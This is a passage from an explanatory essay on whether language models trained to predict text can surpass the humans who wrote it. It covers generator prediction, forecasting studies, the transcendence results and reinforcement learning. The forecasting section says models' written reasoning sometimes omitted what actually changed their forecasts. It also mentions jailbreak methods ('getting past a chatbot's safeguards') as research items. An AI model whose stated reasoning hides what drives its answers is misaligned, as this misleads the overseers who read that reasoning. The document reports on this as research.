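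They then made the task harder by varying the modulus and testing on moduli left out of the training data, which required a network with at least three layers. One part of the first layer picked out the largest numbers so far, which give a rough estimate of the modulus because every number in the sequence is smaller than it. When the researchers replaced this part's output with its output for a sequence with modulus 1,024, the network's predictions often fell below 1,024. Other parts sorted numbers by their remainders for different prime factors. For a modulus of 2,352, which is 2⁴ × 3 × 7², disabling the part that handled the factor 7 left the network unable to predict the base-7 digits, but it still predicted the base-2 and base-3 digits better than chance.

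A rough estimate of the modulus can be enough. Suppose the largest number so far is 2,033 and the last five binary digits repeat every 32 numbers. If the modulus is a multiple of 32, it is probably 64 × 32 = 2,048, because 2,033 ÷ 32 ≈ 63.5. Tao and colleagues think the network corrects its estimate in a similar way, though they couldn't fully explain how it gets the higher digits. The method generalized to unseen moduli up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. At that scale they measured how much of a sequence the network had to see before it was right 60% of the time, a much lower standard than in the experiments with a fixed modulus.

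These networks show how predicting differs from writing. The generator has its constants built in and does one multiplication, one addition and one division per number. The network receives only the output, so it has to infer what it needs about the constants. It learned to do this without explicit instruction, because doing so lowered the next-token loss.

### Harder generators

A linear congruential generator is easy to break, so modern software scrambles its output. In a permuted congruential generator, the rule above produces a hidden number, and the program then shifts, combines and rotates that number's binary digits, or bits, and outputs only some of them. One 16-bit version combines the upper half of the hidden number with the lower half, rotates the result by an amount set by the top three bits, and outputs only eight of the sixteen bits.

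*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) reports that transformers learned to predict several such generators, again with values of a and c that they had never seen. The number of outputs a network needed to see to reach 90% accuracy grew as half the square root of the modulus, from 128 for a modulus of 2¹⁶ to 1,024 for 2²², the largest tested. Even when a simpler generator revealed only one bit of each hidden number, a network predicted that bit with 95% accuracy after 256 outputs.

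Published attacks on these generators assume that the attacker knows the modulus and the multiplier, while the networks were given neither. But the attacks work on the full-sized generator, whose hidden number has 128 bits, and the networks were tested on at most 22 bits. If the square-root rule still held at 128 bits, a network would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. These generators also aren't designed to be secure, and Tao and Barkeshli leave open whether transformers could make any progress against ones that are.

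Training also became harder with size. At a modulus of 2²⁰, a network starting from random parameters was stuck at 4% accuracy after 75,000 steps. It did much better when it started from the parameters of a network that had already learned the task at 2¹⁸, with a few easier sequences mixed in at first. The representation of the digits learned at the smaller modulus was still useful at the larger one. Gradient descent can therefore learn some skills only by learning easier versions first. For hashes, the 2019 experiments suggest that starting with fewer rounds stops helping after a round or two.

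All of these networks were trained only on generator output, up to five billion tokens of it. Ordinary web text contains few such sequences, so learning to predict them would lower a model's average loss by too little to justify much of its capacity. A general-purpose language model could therefore have enough capacity for the method and still never learn it.

### Reasoning before each prediction

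Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more than one forward pass to reach an answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an early example in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school math problems when trained to write out its working, and 5.2% when trained to answer immediately. It also cites results for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On artificial tasks that chained simple operations together, Codex's success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation.

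In theory, the gain from writing out steps is large. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer writes down each step the machine takes. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, it adds up the earlier movements, finds the last time the machine was in the same place, and reads what it wrote there. If the number of written steps can grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, some kinds of transformer can solve exactly the problems in PTIME. If the number grows only logarithmically, they can solve only problems in TC⁰. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps makes more problems solvable.

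In Yudkowsky's example, a model has to factor 8051 in one pass to predict "83" straight after it. If the model can write out its working first, it can try dividing by each prime in turn and succeed on the 23rd attempt. It could also notice that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Ordinary next-token training gives the model no chance to do this, because it must predict each token of the human's text immediately, but researchers have changed the training to allow it. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to generate a short hidden passage of reasoning after each token and rewarded passages that made the actual continuation more probable. The model's accuracy on a set of school math problems rose from 5.9% to 10.9% without any training on those problems. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) started from a model that could already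 reason at length, let it think before predicting a token, and rewarded it when the prediction matched the real text. The training concentrated on tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh et al., 2025) instead rewarded reasoning by how much it reduced the next-token loss, compared with predicting the token without reasoning. The model is still scored on predicting text that a person wrote, but it no longer has to match hours of the writer's work in a single pass. Yudkowsky's point that GPT-4 has to predict a carefully written text in about 200 steps therefore applies to the usual training method, but not necessarily to other ways of learning from the same text.

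Extra reasoning steps don't make the hash in the example practical to reverse. Working through SHA-256 in writing would take thousands of tokens for every string tried, and there are 209 billion possible strings. For a string of 20 random letters, no known method is practical on any computer. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right steps, because training can reward a chain of reasoning that leads to the correct letters only if the model produces one.

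*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that AI agents did help to break two factoring records within 16 days in September 2026. For the second record, Weis used Claude to factor a 270-digit number (*RSA-896*, 2026). But according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude adapted existing factoring software, which then used about 30 years of graphics-processor time over ten days, so Claude did not compute the primes from their product in a forward pass.

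### What the hash example proves

The hash example proves that the prediction task has no human ceiling, but it gives no reason to expect superhuman skills from a trained network. A network's failure to invert hashes is equally poor evidence that it will stop at human level. It fails because a forward pass is short and near misses get no credit, and neither obstacle depends on human ability. GPT-4 got a four-digit multiplication wrong that a schoolchild could do on paper, while a two-layer transformer learned to continue sequences with a modulus of four billion, which hardly anyone could do by looking at them.

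## Predicting facts the writer had to observe

Unlike inverting a hash, predicting the result of an experiment gets easier with partial knowledge, so gradient descent can improve a model's predictions in small steps. Researchers can test whether a model becomes better than human experts by hiding a result and having both guess it, so that the experts, like the model, must predict the result without observing it.

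### Neuroscience abstracts

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe BrainBench, a test where the task is to tell a real abstract from an altered version. They rewrote the findings in 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the Journal of Neuroscience, leaving the background and methods alone. The altered version might swap the roles of two brain regions, or change "decreases" to "increases" throughout.

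Luo and colleagues computed each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. This used the training loss directly as a forecast, so the models never had to answer a question. Suppose two versions differ in one word, and a model assigns a probability of 60% to "increased" and 30% to "decreased". If the rest of the text is equally likely either way, the total loss is exactly one bit lower on the version with "increased", so that version counts as the model's choice.

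Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on BrainBench. The 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on that item raised the human score to 66.2%. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did slightly better than versions of the same models tuned for conversation, so the models got whatever skill the benchmark measures from predicting text.

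The models may have already been trained on the abstracts. To check, Luo and colleagues first compared each model's perplexity with how well zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink the same text. If a model predicts a passage well but zlib compresses it poorly, the model has probably memorized it. The models showed this pattern on the Gettysburg Address but not on the BrainBench abstracts. However, the method can't reliably detect a paper that appeared only once in a model's training text. When it was tried on models whose training text is public, scientific articles from that text scored much like articles that weren't in it.

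Two other checks are more convincing. Abstracts from early 2023 had more time than later ones to leak into the training text as preprints, but the models did no better on them. Luo and colleagues also trained a fairly small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in BrainBench, and it still beat the experts.

Choosing the right abstract may not amount to forecasting an experiment. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed between versions, so they were evidently using the background and methods. But scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and they usually write it to lead up to that result. The comparison with the experts is fair because they could use the same hints, but someone deciding whether to run a new experiment wouldn't have them.

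*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. These models process a study's findings before its methods, so they can hardly be reasoning from design to outcome as a neuroscientist would. More likely, models trained in either direction have learned which statements about the brain tend to go together. The pattern of errors also suggests that the models aren't copying expert judgment. The difficulty of test items for models had an average correlation of only 0.15 with their difficulty for experts, compared with 0.75 between models.

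### Experiments on people

Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4's forecasts of 70 survey experiments in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026). The experiments, on 119,330 Americans, had measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the surveys in the role of many different Americans, some shown the message and some not. The forecast was the difference between the two groups' average answers.

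These forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of a group of people. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results can't explain it. A second collection contained 15 "megastudies", each comparing many treatments. The correlations there were lower, but the model still matched the pooled forecasts of experts.

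GPT-4 was much worse at judging the size of an effect. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, notes that its estimates were around twice the real figures. This kind of error doesn't lower a correlation. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 8 points correlate perfectly with the real changes. Someone could rely on such forecasts to choose a message, but not to plan a study. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a study planned around a doubled estimate would have only a quarter of the participants it needed.

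Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, also found that GPT-4 and human experts were about equally accurate, in this case at predicting the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perception. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, and the average forecast of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5's forecasts was only 0.07.

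Neither study shows a model clearly beating experts, and GPT-4 had been post-trained, so we can't credit its results to prediction training alone. The survey method is also a form of imitation, though the model imitates the experiment's participants rather than the scientists studying them. Both sides of the argument would expect a model that has read a lot of human opinion to do this well. Bickley adds that averaging human and model forecasts worked better than using either alone, so GPT-4 must have made somewhat different mistakes from the human forecasters.

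### Experiments on AI systems

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two AI research ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The models had to predict which idea scored better on most of a set of benchmarks. At least one idea in every test pair came from a paper that appeared after the training data for their main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

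Without further training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner only about half the time. Wen and colleagues call this no better than chance, which may be a little harsh, because they asked about every pair twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. This system got 77% right on the full test of 1,585 pairs. To compare it with people, they chose 45 harder pairs about language models and had five researchers with relevant experience judge each one. The system got 29 right. The researchers' majority vote got 22, slightly fewer than expected from guessing. Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the scores were in, gives 27. The system therefore beat typical experts by a fairly large margin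 and the best ones by two pairs.

A new method usually beats the older ones in the paper that introduces it, so a model could do well by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system more likely to choose them. It got 63.6% right on a set of projects that had never been public. Leaked answers can't explain that result, but it is well below 77%.

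This result required fine-tuning on outcomes as well as ordinary text prediction, but the two are similar. Fine-tuning on outcomes is in effect next-token training on documents where only the winner's name counts. In ordinary papers, that token is one among thousands of easier ones. The same fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5 from 45.0% to just 53.7%, so the 6,000 pairs can't have contained an easy trick. GPT-4.1 apparently contained much more relevant information, and the fine-tuning trained it to use that information. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later study, also found that fine-tuning works, with inexpensive models matching or beating frontier models at comparing ideas.

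### Health records

The closest real counterpart to the ammonia example is Delphi-2M, a transformer described in Nature in 2025 that predicts the next event in a person's health history. Its tokens stand for diagnoses and similar events instead of words. Its developers trained it on the records of about 400,000 people in Britain, then tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark without adjusting it. It predicts more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models that each predict only one.

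Delphi-2M shows that a network can learn a good deal about how illnesses follow one another from next-event training, even without reading any prose. But the comparison is with other statistical tools, so it doesn't show whether the model predicts patients' futures better than the doctors who wrote the diagnoses.

Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah warn against trusting such models too quickly in Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026). Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely a patient is to return within 30 days. The model samples 100 possible continuations of the patient's record, finds a readmission in 60 of them, and reports a 60% risk. Bedi, Fries and Shah point out that this is a frequency among simulated patients, and is usable as a risk only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of real patients with that score come back. Otherwise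 doctors may overtreat some people and miss others who are in danger.

They distinguish simulating from predicting more sharply than the mathematics justifies, since samples from a perfect predictor would contain readmissions at the right rate. But real models make mistakes, which build up in a simulated history as they do in generated text. A hundred samples are also too few for rare events. Even with a perfect model, a complication with a 1% risk would be missing from all 100 histories more than a third of the time.

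Stanford HAI also recommends checking whether models rely on administrative clues, such as discharge codes, instead of medical conditions. The loss measures only how well a model predicts what the hospital will record, and paperwork is sometimes a better guide to that than the patient's disease. A model that relies on paperwork could then lose its accuracy at another hospital where the paperwork is different.

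### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, answers can't leak while the questions are still open, because no one has observed the outcomes yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus has regularly compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

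| Period | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. Working backward from that figure gives a margin of error of around six points in either direction, so either team could have had a modest real advantage. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots also varied widely in skill, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

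The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in earlier contests. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events and so depend less on looking up past data. However, the institute had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and it used statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems.

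These contests show what AI can do, but they provide very little evidence about what next-token training does by itself. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. The bots' rapid improvement between 2025 and 2026 could have come from better base models, more reinforcement learning or better search, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

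### Forecasting with and without written reasoning

Christiano's test is whether a model forecasts better directly or by writing out the steps a person would take. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) assumed that steps were needed, because forecasting "often requires computation beyond a single forward pass". It prompted GPT-4 to restate the question, add relevant information from its training, and check its answer against how often similar events had happened.

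More recent evidence suggests that the steps add little accuracy. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events, usually with several articles in the prompt. They compared the larger model's normal forecasts with the answers it gave when made to skip its reasoning. On the main test, the two matched on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the answer without reasoning was wrong, with reasoning the model corrected it 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

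The written reasoning also didn't always reflect what determined the forecast. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. This changed the forecast substantially in 460 cases, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it would have from random variation, so a reader couldn't have told from it that the missing article mattered.

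This counts against the idea that accurate forecasts come mostly from imitated reasoning, but the models are poorly suited to answering Christiano's question. Reinforcement learning had rewarded them for reaching correct forecasts after reasoning, which may have taught them to do in a forward pass what an earlier version had to write out. If so, the direct answers would still depend partly on human reasoning steps. On the other hand, the models had practiced reasoning first, so forcing them to answer immediately put the direct forecasts at a disadvantage.

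Wen and colleagues compared fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of research ideas alone with fine-tuning it on its own written reasoning, using only reasoning that had reached the correct answer.

| Fine-tuning | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4% |
| Outcomes only | 77.0% |
| Reasoning chosen at random | 48.0% |
| Reasoning chosen by a model | 47.8% |

Direct prediction does much better here, partly because the reasoning was bad. GPT-4.1 started near 50%, so a lot of the reasoning that reached the right answer must have done so by luck. Better reasoning might have helped, but it is hard to say where it would have come from. Copying people's reasoning is a good strategy only when that reasoning works, and the human experts, who also gave reasons for their predictions, were right by majority vote less than half the time.

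*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested 13 models on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving a model lessons from past experiments improved its ranking of untried changes in the same setting, raising the rank correlation with the true results by 0.27. Such lessons could help more than switching to another model or having the model reason for longer.

Among these studies, only BrainBench offers good evidence about base models, and it has no condition in which models write out their reasoning. A cleaner version of Christiano's test would compare direct and reasoned forecasts from a base model, with filler as a control. Luo and colleagues suspect that reasoning wouldn't help, because a neuroscience result depends on many weak and noisy signals that a chain of deductions can't combine. In school mathematics, by contrast, each step follows from the one before, and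 writing out the working roughly quadrupled an early model's score. If they are right, the answer to Christiano's question depends on the subject. Models would do best by following human steps where people have a reliable method, and by predicting directly where people have only scattered findings and intuition.

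## Can a model write better than the people it learned from?

The models in BrainBench never had to write anything, because Luo and colleagues took the models' forecasts from their loss. An abstract sampled from one of the base models would have resembled what a typical neuroscientist might publish, mistakes included. A network can have an ability that its ordinary output doesn't show. For example, a network might infer from a patient's record that a drug is causing the tremors, and from earlier notes that this doctor attributes every symptom to the liver. To get a low loss, it has to predict the doctor's wrong diagnosis, so it will usually write that diagnosis too.

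### Why faithful sampling brings no gain

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model can outperform the best of the experts who produced its training text. They call this transcendence. In their basic setting, several experts answer the same range of questions, and the training text gives each question an answer from one expert, picked at random with equal chances. They assume the model has unlimited text and learns from it perfectly.

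The best predictor assigns the true probabilities, so this model ends up with the average of the experts' probabilities. If there are k experts, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x), the model's probability is

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Now give each answer a reward r(x, y), such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward on a question is the sum of every answer's reward times its probability. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so the average can move outside it:

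$$\sum_y r(x,y)\,\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_y r(x,y)\,f_i(y \mid x)\Big)$$

The same holds after averaging over all the test questions. Writing R for the overall expected reward,

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three doctors diagnose correctly 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, the model is right 63.3% of the time. Sampling from it at temperature 1 amounts to picking one of the three doctors at random and asking them.

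A larger network wouldn't help, since the derivation already assumes perfect learning. But the result is about what the model writes, so it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument, which is about how well a model can predict.

### Low temperature as a vote

Suppose two doctors see a patient whose symptoms come from a drug reaction. Each names the drug 40% of the time. When they are wrong, one always blames the liver and the other always suspects an infection. If a model is trained equally on both doctors' answers, its most probable answer is the drug, because the doctors share that answer but not their errors. Sampling at low temperature favors that answer.

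| | Drug reaction (correct) | Liver disease | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second doctor | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Model at temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Model near temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the model does exactly as well as either doctor, as the proof implies. Near temperature 0, it is always right. The improvement comes from combining the doctors, because a low-temperature copy of either one alone would always be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote. They proved that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its single most probable answer does.

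The vote works only if the experts make different mistakes, because lowering the temperature makes a widely shared mistake more frequent. If both doctors had wrongly diagnosed liver disease 60% of the time, the model would also give that diagnosis 60% of the time, and lowering the temperature would reduce its accuracy from 40% to zero.

To test the theory, the researchers trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website whose database for the period held about a billion games. Each network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received the moves and the final result as plain text, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish at three low levels.

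At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500 (the researchers also give a figure of about 1450 for the first). By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000. Each network was the same at every temperature, so it already had the information needed to play this well, but it played worse when its moves were sampled according to their predicted probabilities.

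Most of the improvement came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose, which is by playing sensibly for a while and then blundering. Different players blunder in different ways, so the average across players still favors a decent move.

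The network limited to 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 with added random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in this way. In common positions, the players in the 1500 dataset chose less varied moves than those in the other two. But there were only three datasets, and stronger players may agree more just because they more often find the same good move. The researchers got better evidence from a simulation in which they controlled how much five artificial experts differed. In it, the model beat the best expert when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low.

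The researchers say that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. The network limited to 1000 plays much better than the people it learned from, but it uses chess knowledge they already had collectively.

### Combining what different people know

The no-gain proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real writers mostly stick to their own subjects, and this alone can make a model better than all of them.

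Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 30% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test covering both subjects equally, each scores 60%. Now suppose each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy on either subject is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$$

It beats both experts without any voting. If they wrote equally often about both subjects, it would fall back to 60%.

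Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and the removal of uncorrelated errors skill denoising. For two experts a and b, they proved that transcendence by selection requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where r_x is an expert's expected reward on question x and g is the chance that a given expert wrote the text on it. In words, the person who writes more about a question must tend to be the one who is better at it. In the lawyer example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

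Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas on a made-up world. They replaced the names in a network of real facts with fictional ones, so that no model could already know the facts, and had artificial experts write paragraphs about it. In the denoising test, each expert had only 20% of the facts right. A GPT-2 model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero. The correct answer can be the most common one even when most experts are wrong, because their wrong answers are scattered over many names. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts.

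For selection, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. When there were enough experts, each writing mostly about what they knew, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even if each expert knew just 1% of the facts. This is probably the most familiar way chatbots outdo people. No one person can discuss tax law, organic chemistry and Dostoevsky as competently as a chatbot can, but the chatbot is repeating what different people wrote about each subject.

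Skill generalization, the last item in the taxonomy, is harder because no single expert knows the answer, though several know parts of it. The question might be where a book's author was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that person was born. To test this, Abreu and colleagues showed a one-billion-parameter Llama model 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have worked out. They then asked it for combinations that needed two experts.

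| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which names and relations tend to go together | 20% |
| Model answering immediately | 34% |
| Model trained on more varied wordings of the single facts | 37% |
| Model writing out the intermediate fact | over 60% |

The model could recall almost all of the individual facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. If it names the author first, the problem becomes two questions that some expert could answer. This favors Christiano's view that much of a model's useful thinking happens in the text it writes.

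Yudkowsky's argument, however, also requires models to discover things that their training text doesn't explain. In AGI Friday's example of the new disease, no doctor has written down even part of the explanation, so the model has to infer it from the cases. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of skills. The networks that learned to predict random-number generators are better evidence of such discovery, because nothing in their training sequences stated the method they found.

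### Asking for a person of great insight

Sutskever suggested getting more from a model than any writer put in by asking it how a person of exceptional insight would act. Patel asked where the network would get that person's insight. Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people, though he expected such extrapolation to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

A faithful predictor produces what a human would plausibly have written. Someone might give a base model an unsolved problem in mathematics, followed by "Solution, by the wisest mathematician who ever lived". Pages that begin like this come mostly from cranks, novelists and people making jokes. If one such page in 10,000 contained a correct proof, a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would write a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, even if its network could work out a correct one every time.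 Lowering the temperature would make correct proofs even rarer, because a crank's proof is the more likely continuation.

A weak model might continue the text as if the heading were true, whereas a strong one is better at identifying who actually writes pages with such headings. The same difficulty affects cleverer prompts. Making the page look like an article in a leading journal would rule out most cranks. But a good predictor might use the fact that the problem is still open to predict that the article is a hoax, or that its proof contains an error the referees missed. A future date on the article would be good evidence that it is fiction.

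This worry doesn't refute Sutskever. The person he imagines never wrote anything, so two networks with the same loss on all human text could respond to the prompt differently. One might imitate the crank, while the other might extrapolate from the differences it had learned between weak and strong mathematicians.

There is some evidence that networks can extrapolate like this when the training data include scores. Zhang and colleagues cite Decision Transformer, a network trained to predict records of behavior along with how well each attempt went. When asked for a better result than any in its training data, it could sometimes produce one. It might do this by combining the best parts of different attempts. Suppose one driver took 20 minutes for the first half of a trip and 40 for the second, while another took 40 and then 20. A model asked for a 40-minute trip can join the two fast halves.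 Shlomi's suggestion of naming the winner before the chess moves relies on the same idea.

Ordinary text rarely comes with such a reliable score. A book's sales or an essay's upvotes measure what people liked, which may be quite different from what was true. The prompt will probably work best where the training text includes many clearly labeled levels of skill, and worst for the original insights that Patel was asking about.

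### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to match anyone. If it rewards correct answers, the best possible model always answers correctly, whether or not any human could. The no-gain proof doesn't apply, because the training target is no longer an average of experts.

The model still has to produce a good answer before training can reward it. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and an automatic checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

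$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero (the real formula adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero). Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

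In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only draws out ones the base model already had. They gave base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at pass@128.

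Two invented problems show how training can raise one score while lowering the other.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but the model no longer solves problem B. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already write the reasoning that the trained models produce.

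Lucky guesses can inflate a pass@256 score. Answers in the AIME, an American high-school math competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On a set of school math questions, a base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. Their results on programming tasks, where guessing hardly helps, followed the same pattern.

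Later work traced most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a four-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, and swapped in the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. The base model alone got 10.0% right on a single attempt, the trained model 19.3%, and the mixture 18.4%. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's self-checks, lowered the base model's score to 4.5%.

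The same researchers tested whether reinforcement learning just has the same effect as lowering the temperature. They sampled each complete solution from the base model in proportion to the fourth power of its probability, which is like applying a temperature of 0.25 to whole solutions. On easier problems, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME problems, it did not consistently improve accuracy. Besides making likely solutions more likely, reinforcement learning had changed a few decisions in ways that the base model's probabilities didn't indicate, although the base model could continue from those decisions by itself.

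Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models. When answers had a tight length limit, most of the change in score came from whether the model finished within it. When the limit was loose enough, the trained models mainly improved in reliability. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled or read the solutions. The starting models had already learned to reason at length, largely by copying stronger models, so there may have been little left for reinforcement learning to add.

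### When reinforcement learning adds something new

Most of the studies that find new abilities control what the model learned beforehand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths, and counted a solution only if every step was correct. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of up to ten operations. But when they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, pass@128 improved both at those lengths and at 15 to 20, where the base model had almost always failed.

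They attribute the conflicting results to differences in problem difficulty. Reinforcement learning sharpens existing skills when the base model has already seen plenty of similar problems, and fails when the problems are far too hard for the model. It can add new skills on problems between these extremes, at what they call the model's edge of competence. Standard math and programming tests resemble much ordinary training text, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities on them.

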